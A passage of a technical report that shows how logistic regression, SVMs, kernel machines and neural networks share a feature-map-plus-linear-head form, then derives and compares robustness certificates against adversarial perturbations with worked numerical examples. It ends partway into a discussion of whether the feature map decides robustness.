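# Classifiers as a feature map followed by a linear function: what the common form shows about adversarial robustness

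## How logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks take one form

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or identify a picture of a handwritten digit as one of ten numerals. The input is usually a vector of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and training sets the classifier's parameters from labelled examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks are widely used classifiers with different training methods, but they all compute a prediction in the same two steps. First, a function φ, called the feature map, turns the input into a vector of features φ(x). Then a linear function of those features gives a number, called the score. When there are two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class.

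The common form is useful for studying adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to keep its prediction under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Such changes very often alter the predicted class, and in more than one family of classifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade both support vector machines and neural networks after training, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Since more than one family has this weakness, it makes sense to start from the structure they share. That structure yields a robustness certificate for any classifier with a known limit on how far its features can move when the input moves, but it guarantees nothing without that limit.

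### The form

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is

sign(w·φ(x) + b)

Here w is a vector with as many entries as φ(x), the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and b is a number called the bias. Together, w and b make up the linear head. The feature vectors with score zero form a hyperplane, which is the flat boundary between the two classes in feature space. The boundary in input space may be curved because φ may be nonlinear.

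With many classes, the head has a matrix W with one row per class and a vector b with one bias per class. It computes the scores Wφ(x) + b and predicts the class with the largest score. Class i scores higher than class j exactly when (W_i − W_j)·φ(x) + b_i − b_j is positive, so comparing any two classes is a binary classification with weights W_i − W_j and bias b_i − b_j. The separate bias is optional. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) removes it by appending a constant 1 to the features and treating each bias as one more weight.

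### Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine

Logistic regression estimates the probability of class +1 as σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The feature map is the identity, φ(x) = x. Suppose the user wants to predict +1 whenever the probability is at least τ. Because σ always increases, it has an inverse, ln(τ/(1−τ)), and

σ(w·x + b) ≥ τ exactly when w·x + b − ln(τ/(1−τ)) ≥ 0.

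Changing the threshold τ changes only the bias. At τ = 0.5 the shift is zero. At τ = 0.9 the bias falls by ln 9, about 2.2, and the boundary moves parallel to itself because w is unchanged. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) applies the same identity to a much larger model, a language model choosing between two answer tokens. It subtracts ln(τ/(1−τ)) from the positive token's score, so that the chosen token shows whether the model's probability reaches τ. For thresholds drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the 99th percentile of the shift's size was 5.15.

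Multiclass logistic regression uses the softmax, which exponentiates each class's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the largest score also has the largest probability, and the prediction rule again takes the form above.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) has the same φ and prediction rule as logistic regression, but training picks w and b differently. For an example x with label y, write m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. Logistic regression minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^(−m)) over the training set. The usual SVM minimises the sum of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), plus a multiple of the squared length of w. The logistic and hinge losses are 0.13 and 0 at m = 2, 0.69 and 1 at m = 0, and 1.31 and 2 at m = −1. The hinge loss is zero once m reaches 1, so examples well on the correct side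 of the boundary do not affect it. The examples that do affect it are called support vectors. Penalising the length of w widens the strip between the classes, whose width is 2/‖w‖.

Practitioners commonly add the same penalty to logistic regression, which then differs from a support vector machine only in its loss. Someone given only w and b could not tell which method produced them.

### Kernel machines and random features

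No straight line separates the points inside a circle from the points outside it. The remedy of Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, was to send the inputs through a nonlinear map, chosen in advance, into a space of many more dimensions, and to build the hyperplane there. For an input with two coordinates, take

φ(x) = (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²), w = (−1, 0, 0, −1), b = 1.

The score is 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside. This circular boundary in the two-dimensional input space corresponds to a flat boundary in the four-dimensional feature space.

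Cortes and Vapnik pointed out that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 input coordinates can require a feature space with a billion dimensions. A kernel avoids working in that space directly. It is a function k(x, x′) equal to φ(x)·φ(x′) that a computer can evaluate without computing φ(x) or φ(x′). For the φ above, the general formula for polynomial kernels in *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives k(x, x′) = (x·x′)². With x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1), the four products of features add up to 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25, and the kernel gives 5² = 25.

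Replacing φ by k works only if the head, too, needs nothing beyond kernel values. The representer theorem, which Hofmann and colleagues state, supplies this. For a large class of training problems that penalise the length of w, the best w is a weighted sum of the features of the training examples, w = Σ α_i φ(x_i). Substituting this into the form gives the score

Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b,

and φ has disappeared from the computation. In an SVM the weights α_i are zero except at the support vectors. Any classifier of this kind is a kernel machine, whatever loss produced the weights: Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, train theirs with the hinge, logistic and square losses in turn. Hofmann and colleagues describe one that needs no optimisation at all. Its w is the average feature vector of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones,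 and the prediction is the class whose average is nearer.

The kernel also fixes how far apart two feature vectors lie. Expanding the square gives

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′),

the distance in which Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, already treated the SVM as a linear classifier. The popular Gaussian kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²), with a width h that the user picks. Its features have infinitely many coordinates, yet their geometry is simple. Since k(x, x) = 1, every feature vector has length one, so all of them lie on a sphere, as *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) points out. Two inputs at distance r have features at distance √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2h²)). With h = 1, inputs 0.1 apart have features almost exactly 0.1 apart, inputs 1 apart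 have features 0.89 apart, and no pair of inputs, however distant, has features as much as √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

Kernel machines become slow on large datasets, because each prediction sums over the training examples. Random features, which Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht introduced in 2007, replace the implicit φ with a finite one that a program can write out. Yadav and colleagues give the recipe. Many kernels, the Gaussian among them, are averages of the form E[ς(r·x) ς(r·x′)], where ς is a simple function of one number and r is a random vector from a known distribution. Draw m such vectors, stack them as the rows of a matrix R, and set

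φ(x) = ς(Rx)/√m.

The dot product of two of these feature vectors is a sample average that approximates the kernel more closely as m grows. The head w = Σ α_i φ(x_i) is now a list of m numbers, so the computation needed for a prediction no longer depends on the size of the training set.

### Neural networks

A random-feature classifier is a kind of neural network, with one hidden layer of random, frozen weights followed by a trained output layer. Training the hidden layer as well gives an ordinary neural network. Its feature map is everything before the last layer, and its last layer is the linear head. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the network as f(x) = W g_θ(x), where θ contains the parameters of all the earlier layers and g_θ is φ in this report's notation.

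A small case shows what a hidden layer contributes. Let the input be two bits, and let the class be +1 when exactly one of them is 1. No line in the plane separates these classes. Now take

φ(x) = (max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)), w = (1, −2), b = −0.5.

The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both have features (1, 0) and score 0.5. The input (0,0) has features (0, 0) and (1,1) has features (2, 1), and both score −0.5. The hidden layer maps the four inputs to points where a line can separate the two classes. Its weights here come from a hand calculation, but in practice training finds them together with the head.

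A neural network of any depth can be written in this form, with everything before the final layer as the feature map and the final layer as the linear function. Language models also fit. Lee and Kondor note that a language model applies a linear map with a bias to its final hidden state to get one score per vocabulary item, so choosing the next token is a classification with one class per vocabulary item.

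The families differ mostly in how φ is chosen. In their textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe learning φ as the strategy of deep learning, whereas older methods relied on features that someone fixed beforehand.

| Model | Feature map φ | Fixed before training | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | φ(x) = x | φ | w and b, with the logistic loss |
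| Linear SVM | φ(x) = x | φ | w and b, with the hinge loss |
| Kernel SVM | implicit in the kernel k | k, and with it φ | the weights α_i, which determine w, and b |
| Random features | ς(Rx)/√m | R, after one random draw | w and b |
| Neural network | all layers before the last | the architecture | the parameters θ of φ, together with W and b |

A feature map can be partly fixed and partly learned. Yadav and colleagues also study recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that multiply the input by a matrix before applying the kernel. Training alternates between fitting the weights α_i and updating the matrix from the gradients of the current classifier, so part of φ is learned even though the kernel stays the same.

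Support vector machines and neural networks both developed from the perceptron. In Cortes and Vapnik's account, Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1962 was a network of simple units that nobody knew how to train as a whole, so Rosenblatt fixed the early weights and adjusted only those of the output unit, which means that φ was fixed and w was learned. In 1964 Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer combined the perceptron's learning rule with kernels to create the kernel perceptron. Backpropagation, which several groups published in 1985 and 1986, made it possible to adjust all the weights, including those in φ. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik combined kernels with the widest-margin hyperplane in 1992, and three years later Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to data that no hyperplane separates perfectly. They called the result a support-vector network and drew it as a perceptron with two layers.

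### The split between features and head is not unique

Nothing in the predictions of a classifier says where φ ends and the head begins. Take any invertible matrix A, replace φ(x) by Aφ(x), and replace w by the inverse transpose of A applied to w. The two changes cancel:

(A^(−T)w)·(Aφ(x)) = w·φ(x).

Multiplying a feature by a constant and dividing its weight by the same constant leaves every score unchanged, but it can change the feature-space margin, which is the distance from φ(x) to the separating hyperplane. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and φ(x) = (2, 1). The score is 10 and the length of w is 5, so the margin is 10/5 = 2. If we multiply the first feature by ten and divide its weight by ten, φ(x) becomes (20, 1) and w becomes (0.3, 4). The score is still 10, but the margin is now about 2.49. We can therefore learn very little about a classifier from its feature-space margin unless we also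 know how far those features move when the input moves.

Lee and Kondor prove a converse. If two models with d features give identical scores on every input, then an invertible matrix of this kind relates their features, provided that the feature vectors span all d dimensions and both head matrices have rank d. The second condition requires at least as many classes as features. A language model with tens of thousands of vocabulary items can meet it, but an image classifier with 512 features and ten classes cannot, so its scores determine its features even less. Inner layers have the same freedom as the last one, because the weights of the next layer can undo any invertible linear change to a hidden layer, as *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out.

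Kernel machines are a partial exception. One kernel generally has several feature maps, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes. For example, the three features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) yield the same kernel as the four in the circle example. But the formula for distance involves only k, so the choice of kernel determines the distances, whichever of its feature maps is used.

The split can also put the entire score in the new feature map, so that φ′(x) = w·φ(x) + b and the new head has w′ = 1 and b′ = 0. With many classes, the new features are the list of scores and the new head is the identity matrix. Any classifier that thresholds a score therefore has the common form, so any conclusions about robustness must come from facts about a particular φ and a particular head.

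### Terms for robustness

An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a change δ that makes the classifier predict a different class for x + δ than for x. A norm measures the size of δ, which can be at most a budget ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every pixel of an image by up to ε.

When a given norm measures perturbations of x, the dual norm of w is the largest change in w·x that a perturbation of size one can cause. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. In general, ℓp and ℓq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1. If w = (3, 4), its ℓ2 norm is 5 and its ℓ1 norm is 7, so a perturbation of size 0.1 can change a linear classifier's score by up to 0.5 when its size is measured in ℓ2 and by up to 0.7 when it is measured in ℓ∞.

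The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest L such that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L times r. Both φ and the scores can have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues observe that the predicted class cannot, because it jumps at the decision boundary.

A certificate is a proven distance, called the certified radius, within which no perturbation changes the prediction. It does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, and a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can have a large certified radius there. Brau and colleagues stress that being certifiable is also different from being robust. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. Conversely, a network may be hard to fool even though nobody knows how to prove it.

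Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε. Robust accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after a particular attack has searched for a perturbation within ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because a certificate may understate the radius within which the prediction holds. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since the attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error. If certified accuracy is 60% and accuracy under attack is 70%, the true figure is between 60% and 70%. Exact verification would close the gap, but it is NP-complete for the common networks whose units compute max(0, z), so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

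### Models that fit badly

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is x₁ at most 0.5?", and outputs the value of the leaf that the input reaches. To write it in the common form, let φ(x) have one coordinate per leaf, equal to 1 for the leaf that x reaches and 0 elsewhere, and let w list the values of the leaves. An arbitrarily small increase from x₁ = 0.5 can send the input to a different leaf and move its features by √2, so φ has no finite Lipschitz constant. Absorbing the score into φ does not help, because the score is also discontinuous.

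Trees therefore have their own verification methods. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that verifies a single tree in time proportional to its size. For ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, the paper turns the problem into a search for cliques in a graph. On models from ten datasets, this method ran hundreds of times faster than an earlier one based on integer programming. According to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), earlier work had proved the ensemble problem NP-complete for perturbations in any ℓp norm, even when each tree has only one split.

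Attention layers, which language models depend on, are a less serious mismatch. Their output varies continuously with the input, but Brau and colleagues list them as the exception among standard network layers, which otherwise have finite Lipschitz constants.

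## The robustness certificate that the common form gives

The feature-space margin is how far the features must move before the prediction can change. An upper bound on how far allowed perturbations can move the features therefore certifies the prediction as robust whenever the bound is smaller than the margin. For a linear classifier whose features are the inputs, the distance certified this way equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For kernel machines and neural networks, it is usually smaller, sometimes much smaller.

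### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a classifier with scores f(x) = Wφ(x) + b predicts class y at the input x, and let j be any other class. The score gap between them is

f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (W_y − W_j)·φ(x) + b_y − b_j,

which is positive because y has the largest score. Dividing the gap by the length of W_y − W_j gives the distance from φ(x) to the hyperplane on which the two classes tie. The feature-space margin is the smallest of these distances:

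m(x) = min over j ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_j(x)] / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-largest score. If a class scores 1 below class y and its row of W differs from W_y by a vector of length 1, the boundary between them is at distance 1. If another class scores 2 below class y but the difference has length 4, its boundary is closer, at distance 0.5.

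Now let an attacker choose any perturbation δ of size at most ε, in whatever norm the user has picked for inputs. The largest displacement of the features is

D(ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖,

where the displacement itself is an ordinary ℓ2 length.

It remains to compare the two distances. The perturbation changes the score gap by (W_y − W_j)·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)), since the biases cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. The gap therefore shrinks by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ D(ε), and it stays positive as long as D(ε) is less than the gap divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖. Requiring this for every rival class gives the certificate:

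if D(ε) < m(x), no perturbation of size at most ε changes the prediction.

This is Theorem 2 of Nern and colleagues, with biases added. They allow the displacement to equal the margin, but then the perturbed scores can tie, so the strict inequality is safer. Cauchy–Schwarz also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, so the argument covers the Gaussian kernel.

The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so an input that fails it may still be robust. In one of Nern and colleagues' experiments, a classifier stayed correct under attack on 42.2% of test images, but only 13.4% met the condition.

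### The version with a Lipschitz constant

Finding D(ε) exactly means searching over every allowed perturbation, which is about as hard as the original problem. An attack gives only a lower bound on D(ε), and a certificate needs an upper bound, which a Lipschitz constant supplies. If L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of φ, or any number above it, then D(ε) is at most L_φ ε, and the prediction cannot change within the radius

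r(x) = m(x) / L_φ.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) turns this relation into a training method. Maximising the distance to the boundary in input space is intractable for a deep network, so the method maximises the margin in feature space and uses a penalty to keep the Lipschitz constant of φ near 1. The paper's margin formula for many classes scales each row of W to length one but omits the division by ‖W_y − W_j‖. The difference between two unit-length rows can have length 2, so the formula can give twice the true distance. This does little harm in a training objective, but a certificate needs the division.

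Tutorials and surveys usually state a slightly different certificate. For ℓ2 perturbations, Brau and colleagues give the radius as the gap between the two largest scores divided by √2 L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the full score vector. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the same result with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2 when ℓp measures both the perturbation and the change in the scores. The factor √2 arises because moving the score vector an ℓ2 distance d can reduce the gap by at most √2 d, which happens when the largest score falls by d/√2 and the second largest rises by d/√2.

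The certificate with row differences is at least as good as this one when the head does not stretch anything. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Suppose it is at most 1. Then L_φ is also a valid constant for the scores, and the usual radius is the smallest gap divided by √2 L_φ. Write e_y for the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The row difference W_y − W_j comes from applying the transpose of W, which has the same spectral norm, to e_y − e_j, which has length √2. Hence

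‖W_y − W_j‖ ≤ √2 ‖W‖ ≤ √2,

and dividing by the row difference never gives a smaller radius than dividing by √2.

The improvement can be large when two classes have similar rows. For example, a head with rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2) has a spectral norm of about 0.85. The rows differ by (0, 0.4), so if φ(x) = (1, 0.5), the score gap is 0.2. With L_φ = 1, the row difference gives a certified radius of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, while the usual formula gives 0.2/√2, about 0.14.

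This ordering holds only if both formulas use L_φ. The true Lipschitz constant of the scores may be much smaller than the bound obtained from L_φ, for example when the head gives zero weight to the feature that changes most. For a single-number input x, take φ(x) = (x, 3x) and rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). At x = 1 the gap is 1 and L_φ is √10, so the row-difference formula certifies a radius of 0.32. The scores are x/2 and −x/2, and their joint constant is 1/√2. With that constant, the usual formula certifies a radius of 1, which is the exact distance to the boundary at zero.

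### Certificates from local gradients

An older theorem does not separate the features from the head at all. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bound how fast each score gap can fall in the neighbourhood of one particular input. Their theorem applies to any classifier whose scores have continuous gradients. Choose a norm ℓp for perturbations and let ℓq be its dual. For a ball of radius R around x, let G_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f_y(z) − ∇f_j(z)‖_q at any point z in the ball. This is the fastest rate at which the gap to class j can change per unit of perturbation. The prediction is then constant within the radius

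α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_j(x)] / G_j(R) }.

Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the score gap changes by the integral of its gradient dotted with δ. Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to any pair of dual norms, bounds the absolute value of this integral by ‖δ‖_p G_j(R) as long as the line stays inside the ball. A perturbation inside the ball that closes the gap must therefore have norm at least the gap at x divided by G_j(R). The gradient bound holds only inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R, which is why the formula takes a minimum. A larger R raises this cap but can also raise G_j(R), because the larger ball may contain steeper gradients. Any R gives a valid guarantee, so Hein and Andriushchenko use binary search to look for the best one.

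In the common form, the chain rule gives the gradient of the score gap as Jᵀ(W_y − W_j), where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ. The local-gradient theorem uses the maximum length of this gradient over a ball, whereas the certificate r(x) uses the largest spectral norm of J over the whole input space times the length of W_y − W_j. The first quantity cannot exceed the second, because the length of Jᵀ(W_y − W_j) is at most the spectral norm of J times the length of W_y − W_j, and a maximum over a ball cannot exceed the maximum over the whole space. For ℓ2 perturbations, α is therefore at least r(x) if G_j(R) is computed exactly.

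In practice, Hein and Andriushchenko could only bound the length of the gradient. Its square is a sum over pairs of training points for a Gaussian kernel machine, and over pairs of hidden units for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth version of max(0, z). In both cases they bound each pair separately. The method would extend to deeper networks, but the amount of computation grows quickly because it has to handle almost every path through the network separately. They call the kernel bound "not very tight". On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, kernel machines got weaker guarantees than neural networks, which they attribute mostly to the looseness of this bound. The results are therefore not a reliable ranking of the two kinds of classifier.

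Their experiments also measure how much smaller the certificate r(x) is than their local guarantee. For networks with one hidden layer, they computed a second, global guarantee by replacing G_j(R) with ‖W_y − W_j‖ ‖U‖, where U is the hidden layer's weight matrix. This is the common form's certificate with ‖U‖ as the bound on the Lipschitz constant of φ. With 1,024 hidden units and no regularisation, the global radius averaged 0.69 of the local one on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The lowest ratio was 0.13, for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. However, their networks were not designed to have a constant fixed in advance. Brau and colleagues describe networks that are, in an attempt to remove that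 obstacle.

The same paper proposes cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which aims to reduce the denominator by penalising the squared differences between the gradients of the scores at the training points. On MNIST this increased both the guaranteed radius and the size of the perturbations that an attack needed, but on CIFAR-10 it did not significantly improve the guarantees.

### A linear classifier

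With the identity as the feature map, w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The length of w is also 5, so the feature-space margin is 5/5 = 1. The identity has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is also 1.

No larger radius is possible. Wu and Yu give the nearest point on the boundary as x minus the score times w/‖w‖². Here that point is (2, 1) − 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2), which is at distance exactly 1 from x and has score 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. The certificate is exact because the attacker can move the features in any direction, including straight towards the hyperplane.

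For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7 and the radius is 5/7, about 0.714. This radius is also exact, because subtracting 5/7 from both coordinates lowers the score by exactly 5. Hein and Andriushchenko note that their theorem gives the exact radius for any linear classifier and any pair of dual norms. The derivation through Cauchy–Schwarz gives a slightly smaller radius, 1/√2 or about 0.707, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε in two dimensions can have ℓ2 length √2 ε. The difference is tiny here because the two weights are nearly equal. If only one of d weights were nonzero, measuring the features in ℓ2 would shrink the certificate by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072. Measuring the features in ℓ∞ and the row difference in ℓ1 avoids this loss.

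The radius also depends on the decision threshold. Treated as a logistic regression, this classifier gives x a probability of 0.993 of being +1. If the user requires a probability of 0.9 before predicting +1, the bias falls by ln 9 and the score falls to 2.80. The prediction is still +1, but the ℓ2 radius shrinks to 2.80/5, about 0.56.

### A Gaussian kernel machine

Let k(x, x′) = exp(−0.5‖x − x′‖²), and let the score be k(x, (0,0)) − k(x, (2,0)). The score is positive for inputs closer to (0,0) than to (2,0), so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. The true distance from the input x = (0,0) to the boundary is 1.

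In feature space, w = φ(0,0) − φ(2,0). Its squared length is 2 − 2e⁻², so its length is 1.315. The score at the origin is 1 − e⁻² = 0.865, and the feature-space margin is 0.865/1.315 = 0.658. For this kernel, the feature distance √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2)) never exceeds the input distance r, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as r goes to 0. The Lipschitz constant of φ is therefore 1, and the certified radius is 0.658/1, or about 0.66.

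Some of the loss comes from using a Lipschitz constant, which treats the features as if they always moved as fast as they do over tiny distances. The kernel instead gives the exact displacement at distance r, which is √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2)). Setting this equal to 0.658 and solving for r gives a certified radius of 0.70.

The rest of the loss comes from the direction in which the features move. The point on the hyperplane nearest to φ(0,0) is the midpoint between φ(0,0) and φ(2,0), which has length 0.75. Every input has a feature vector of length 1, so no perturbation can take the features to that point. When the input reaches the boundary at (1,0), its features have moved 0.887, but only 0.658 of that is towards the hyperplane. The Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for features that reach the hyperplane by moving straight towards it, which no perturbation can achieve.

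Considering only vectors of length 1 on the hyperplane recovers part of this loss. The nearest such vector to φ(0,0) is at distance 0.702, which converts through the kernel to a certified radius of 0.75 in input space. Even this vector is not the feature vector of any input.

Using local gradients gives a slightly larger certified radius. The score falls at a rate of 0.27 per unit of distance at the origin, and the rate rises to 1.21 at the boundary. With the exact maximum gradient in each ball, the local-gradient theorem certifies a radius of 0.76. The steepest gradient in the ball of that radius is 1.14, and the theorem still applies this rate to the whole path, although most of the path is less steep.

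Hein and Andriushchenko's explicit formula for Gaussian kernels gives 0.62 in this example, less than the simple Lipschitz bound. For the pair of (2,0) with itself, the formula multiplies the largest squared distance, which occurs on the far side of the ball, by the largest kernel value, which occurs on the near side, although no single point attains both.

### A small neural network

The function |x₁| − 1 is a neural network with two hidden units:

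φ(x) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁)), w = (1, 1), b = −1.

At x₁ = 3 the features are (3, 0) and the score is 2. The prediction changes when x₁ falls to 1, so the true distance is 2.

The quickest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. This product is a valid bound because max(0, z) never increases the distance between two numbers. The hidden layer multiplies x₁ by 1 and by −1, so its matrix has spectral norm √2. The head also has norm √2. The product is therefore 2, and the certified radius is 2/2 = 1.

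The hidden layer's norm overestimates the Lipschitz constant of φ. Both x₁ and −x₁ change when x₁ does, but max(0, z) sets one of them to zero. As long as x₁ keeps its sign, only one feature changes, and it changes by the same amount as x₁. If x₁ changes sign, the path through feature space turns a corner, so its endpoints are closer together than the inputs. The Lipschitz constant of φ is therefore 1, and dividing the feature-space margin of 2/√2 by it raises the certified radius to 1.41.

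As with the kernel, the remaining loss comes from the direction in which the features can move. The nearest point on the hyperplane is (2, −1), which the features cannot reach because max(0, z) is never negative. They can only move along the axis from (3, 0) to (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the direction of w, so they travel 2 units to get 1.41 units closer to the hyperplane.

The gradient of the score has length 1 everywhere between x₁ = 3 and x₁ = 1, so the local-gradient argument gives exactly 2. This agrees with Brau and colleagues, who report that any binary score whose gradient has length 1 around the boundary equals the distance to the boundary nearby.

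| Basis of the ℓ2 certificate | Linear | Gaussian kernel | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 1 | not applicable | 1 |
| Feature-space margin and Lipschitz constant of φ | 1 | 0.66 | 1.41 |
| Feature-space margin and exact displacement of φ | 1 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Lipschitz constant of the whole score | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Exact local gradients | 1 | 0.76 | 2 |
| True distance | 1 | 1 | 2 |

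### How the losses grow with depth

In a deep network, the product of layer norms can overestimate the true constant by much more than in this example. The two are equal only if the direction that each layer stretches most, after passing through the activation function, lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the small network these directions are perpendicular, because the hidden layer sends every input to a multiple of (1, −1) and the head responds most to (1, 1), so without the activation function the score would be the same for every input.

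Luo and colleagues describe SeqLip, a refinement that Virmaux and Scaman introduced in 2018 to account for this misalignment. It multiplies the product of norms by a correction for each pair of neighbouring layers. For the small network the correction is one half, which reduces the bound on the score from 2 to the true value of 1. If the most-stretched directions in wide layers were independent and random, the correction would be about 1/π per pair. The plain product for a ten-layer network would then be too large by a factor of π⁹, or about 30,000. The directions in trained networks are not independent, as Luo and colleagues point out, so this figure only illustrates how errors compound with depth.

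According to Luo and colleagues, finding the exact constant is NP-hard in general, and even approximating it is intractable under a standard conjecture about computation. Methods based on integer programming can find exact local constants, but only for small networks. CLEVER, which needs less computation, samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to the maximum. Its estimates are tighter than the product of norms, but they are not certificates, because the samples may miss the steepest point.

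### Why the bound depends on the cut

The same classifier can get different certificates depending on where the feature map ends and the head begins. In the linear example, multiplying the first feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten raises the feature-space margin from 1 to 1.25. But the new feature map has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the certified radius falls to 0.12, although the true distance is still 1.

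The Cauchy–Schwarz step is again the cause. Rescaling in this way preserves the dot product between a row difference and a feature displacement, but not their lengths or the angle between them. Replacing the dot product with the product of the lengths therefore makes the bound depend on a choice of scaling that doesn't affect any prediction. Rotating all the features, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the bound because it preserves angles.

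A change of features can also improve the certificate. In the small network, suppose we divide the first feature by ten and multiply its weight by ten, so that w becomes (10, 1). At x₁ = 3, an input perturbation of size r below 3 then moves the features by only r/10. The feature-space margin is 2/√101, about 0.199, so using the exact displacement at this input certifies a radius of 1.99, up from 1.41. The new w points almost along the axis on which the features move, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is nearly tight. A certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant would not show this gain. That constant is still 1, because the second feature, which is inactive near x₁ = 3, changes at rate 1 when x₁ is negative.

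Moving the cut to the very end, so that the score is the only feature, removes the Cauchy–Schwarz loss. The Lipschitz constant of the whole score is never larger than ‖w‖L_φ, and using its exact value improves the certificate from 0.66 to 0.71 for the kernel machine and from 1.41 to 2 for the network. But the feature map then contains the entire classifier, so finding its constant is the NP-hard problem again. An earlier cut makes the calculation simpler, because the length of a row difference is easy to compute and only φ needs a bound. Every cut gives a valid certificate, so a user can compute several and keep the largest.

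## The view that the feature map decides robustness

The certificate divides a feature-space margin by a bound on how fast the features change with the input. The feature map affects both the margin and the bound, while the head affects only the margin. Some researchers go further and argue that the feature map determines whether a classifier can be robust. Two extreme cases support this view. If a perturbation leaves an image's features unchanged, every head makes the same prediction as before. If a perturbation gives a picture of a cat exactly the same features as a picture of a dog, no head can classify both correctly. Researchers disagree about the cases in between, where the features move only part of the way.

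### Closeness for a judge and closeness for a classifier

Wang, Gao and Qi turned this intuition into theorems in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. They object to the usual definition of an adversarial example, which measures a perturbation with a norm on the input. A person who labels handwritten digits ignores the background pixels, so even a large change there may not affect the label. Their definition therefore includes an "oracle", here called the judge, which decides the true label. The judge is often a group of human annotators, but for malicious PDF files it can be a program that opens the file in a virtual machine and records what happens.

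They split both the classifier and the judge into a feature map and a simple decision. For human vision, they cite neuroscientific evidence that the brain transforms an image in stages, after which a simple rule, such as a linear one, is enough to recognise the object. Any two inputs x and x′ then have two distances, d_J(x, x′) between the judge's features and d_φ(x, x′) between the classifier's. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ that lies within a small distance δ_J of x under d_J and has the same true class, but gets a different prediction from the classifier. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same prediction to two inputs that are this close under d_J and that the judge puts in the same class.

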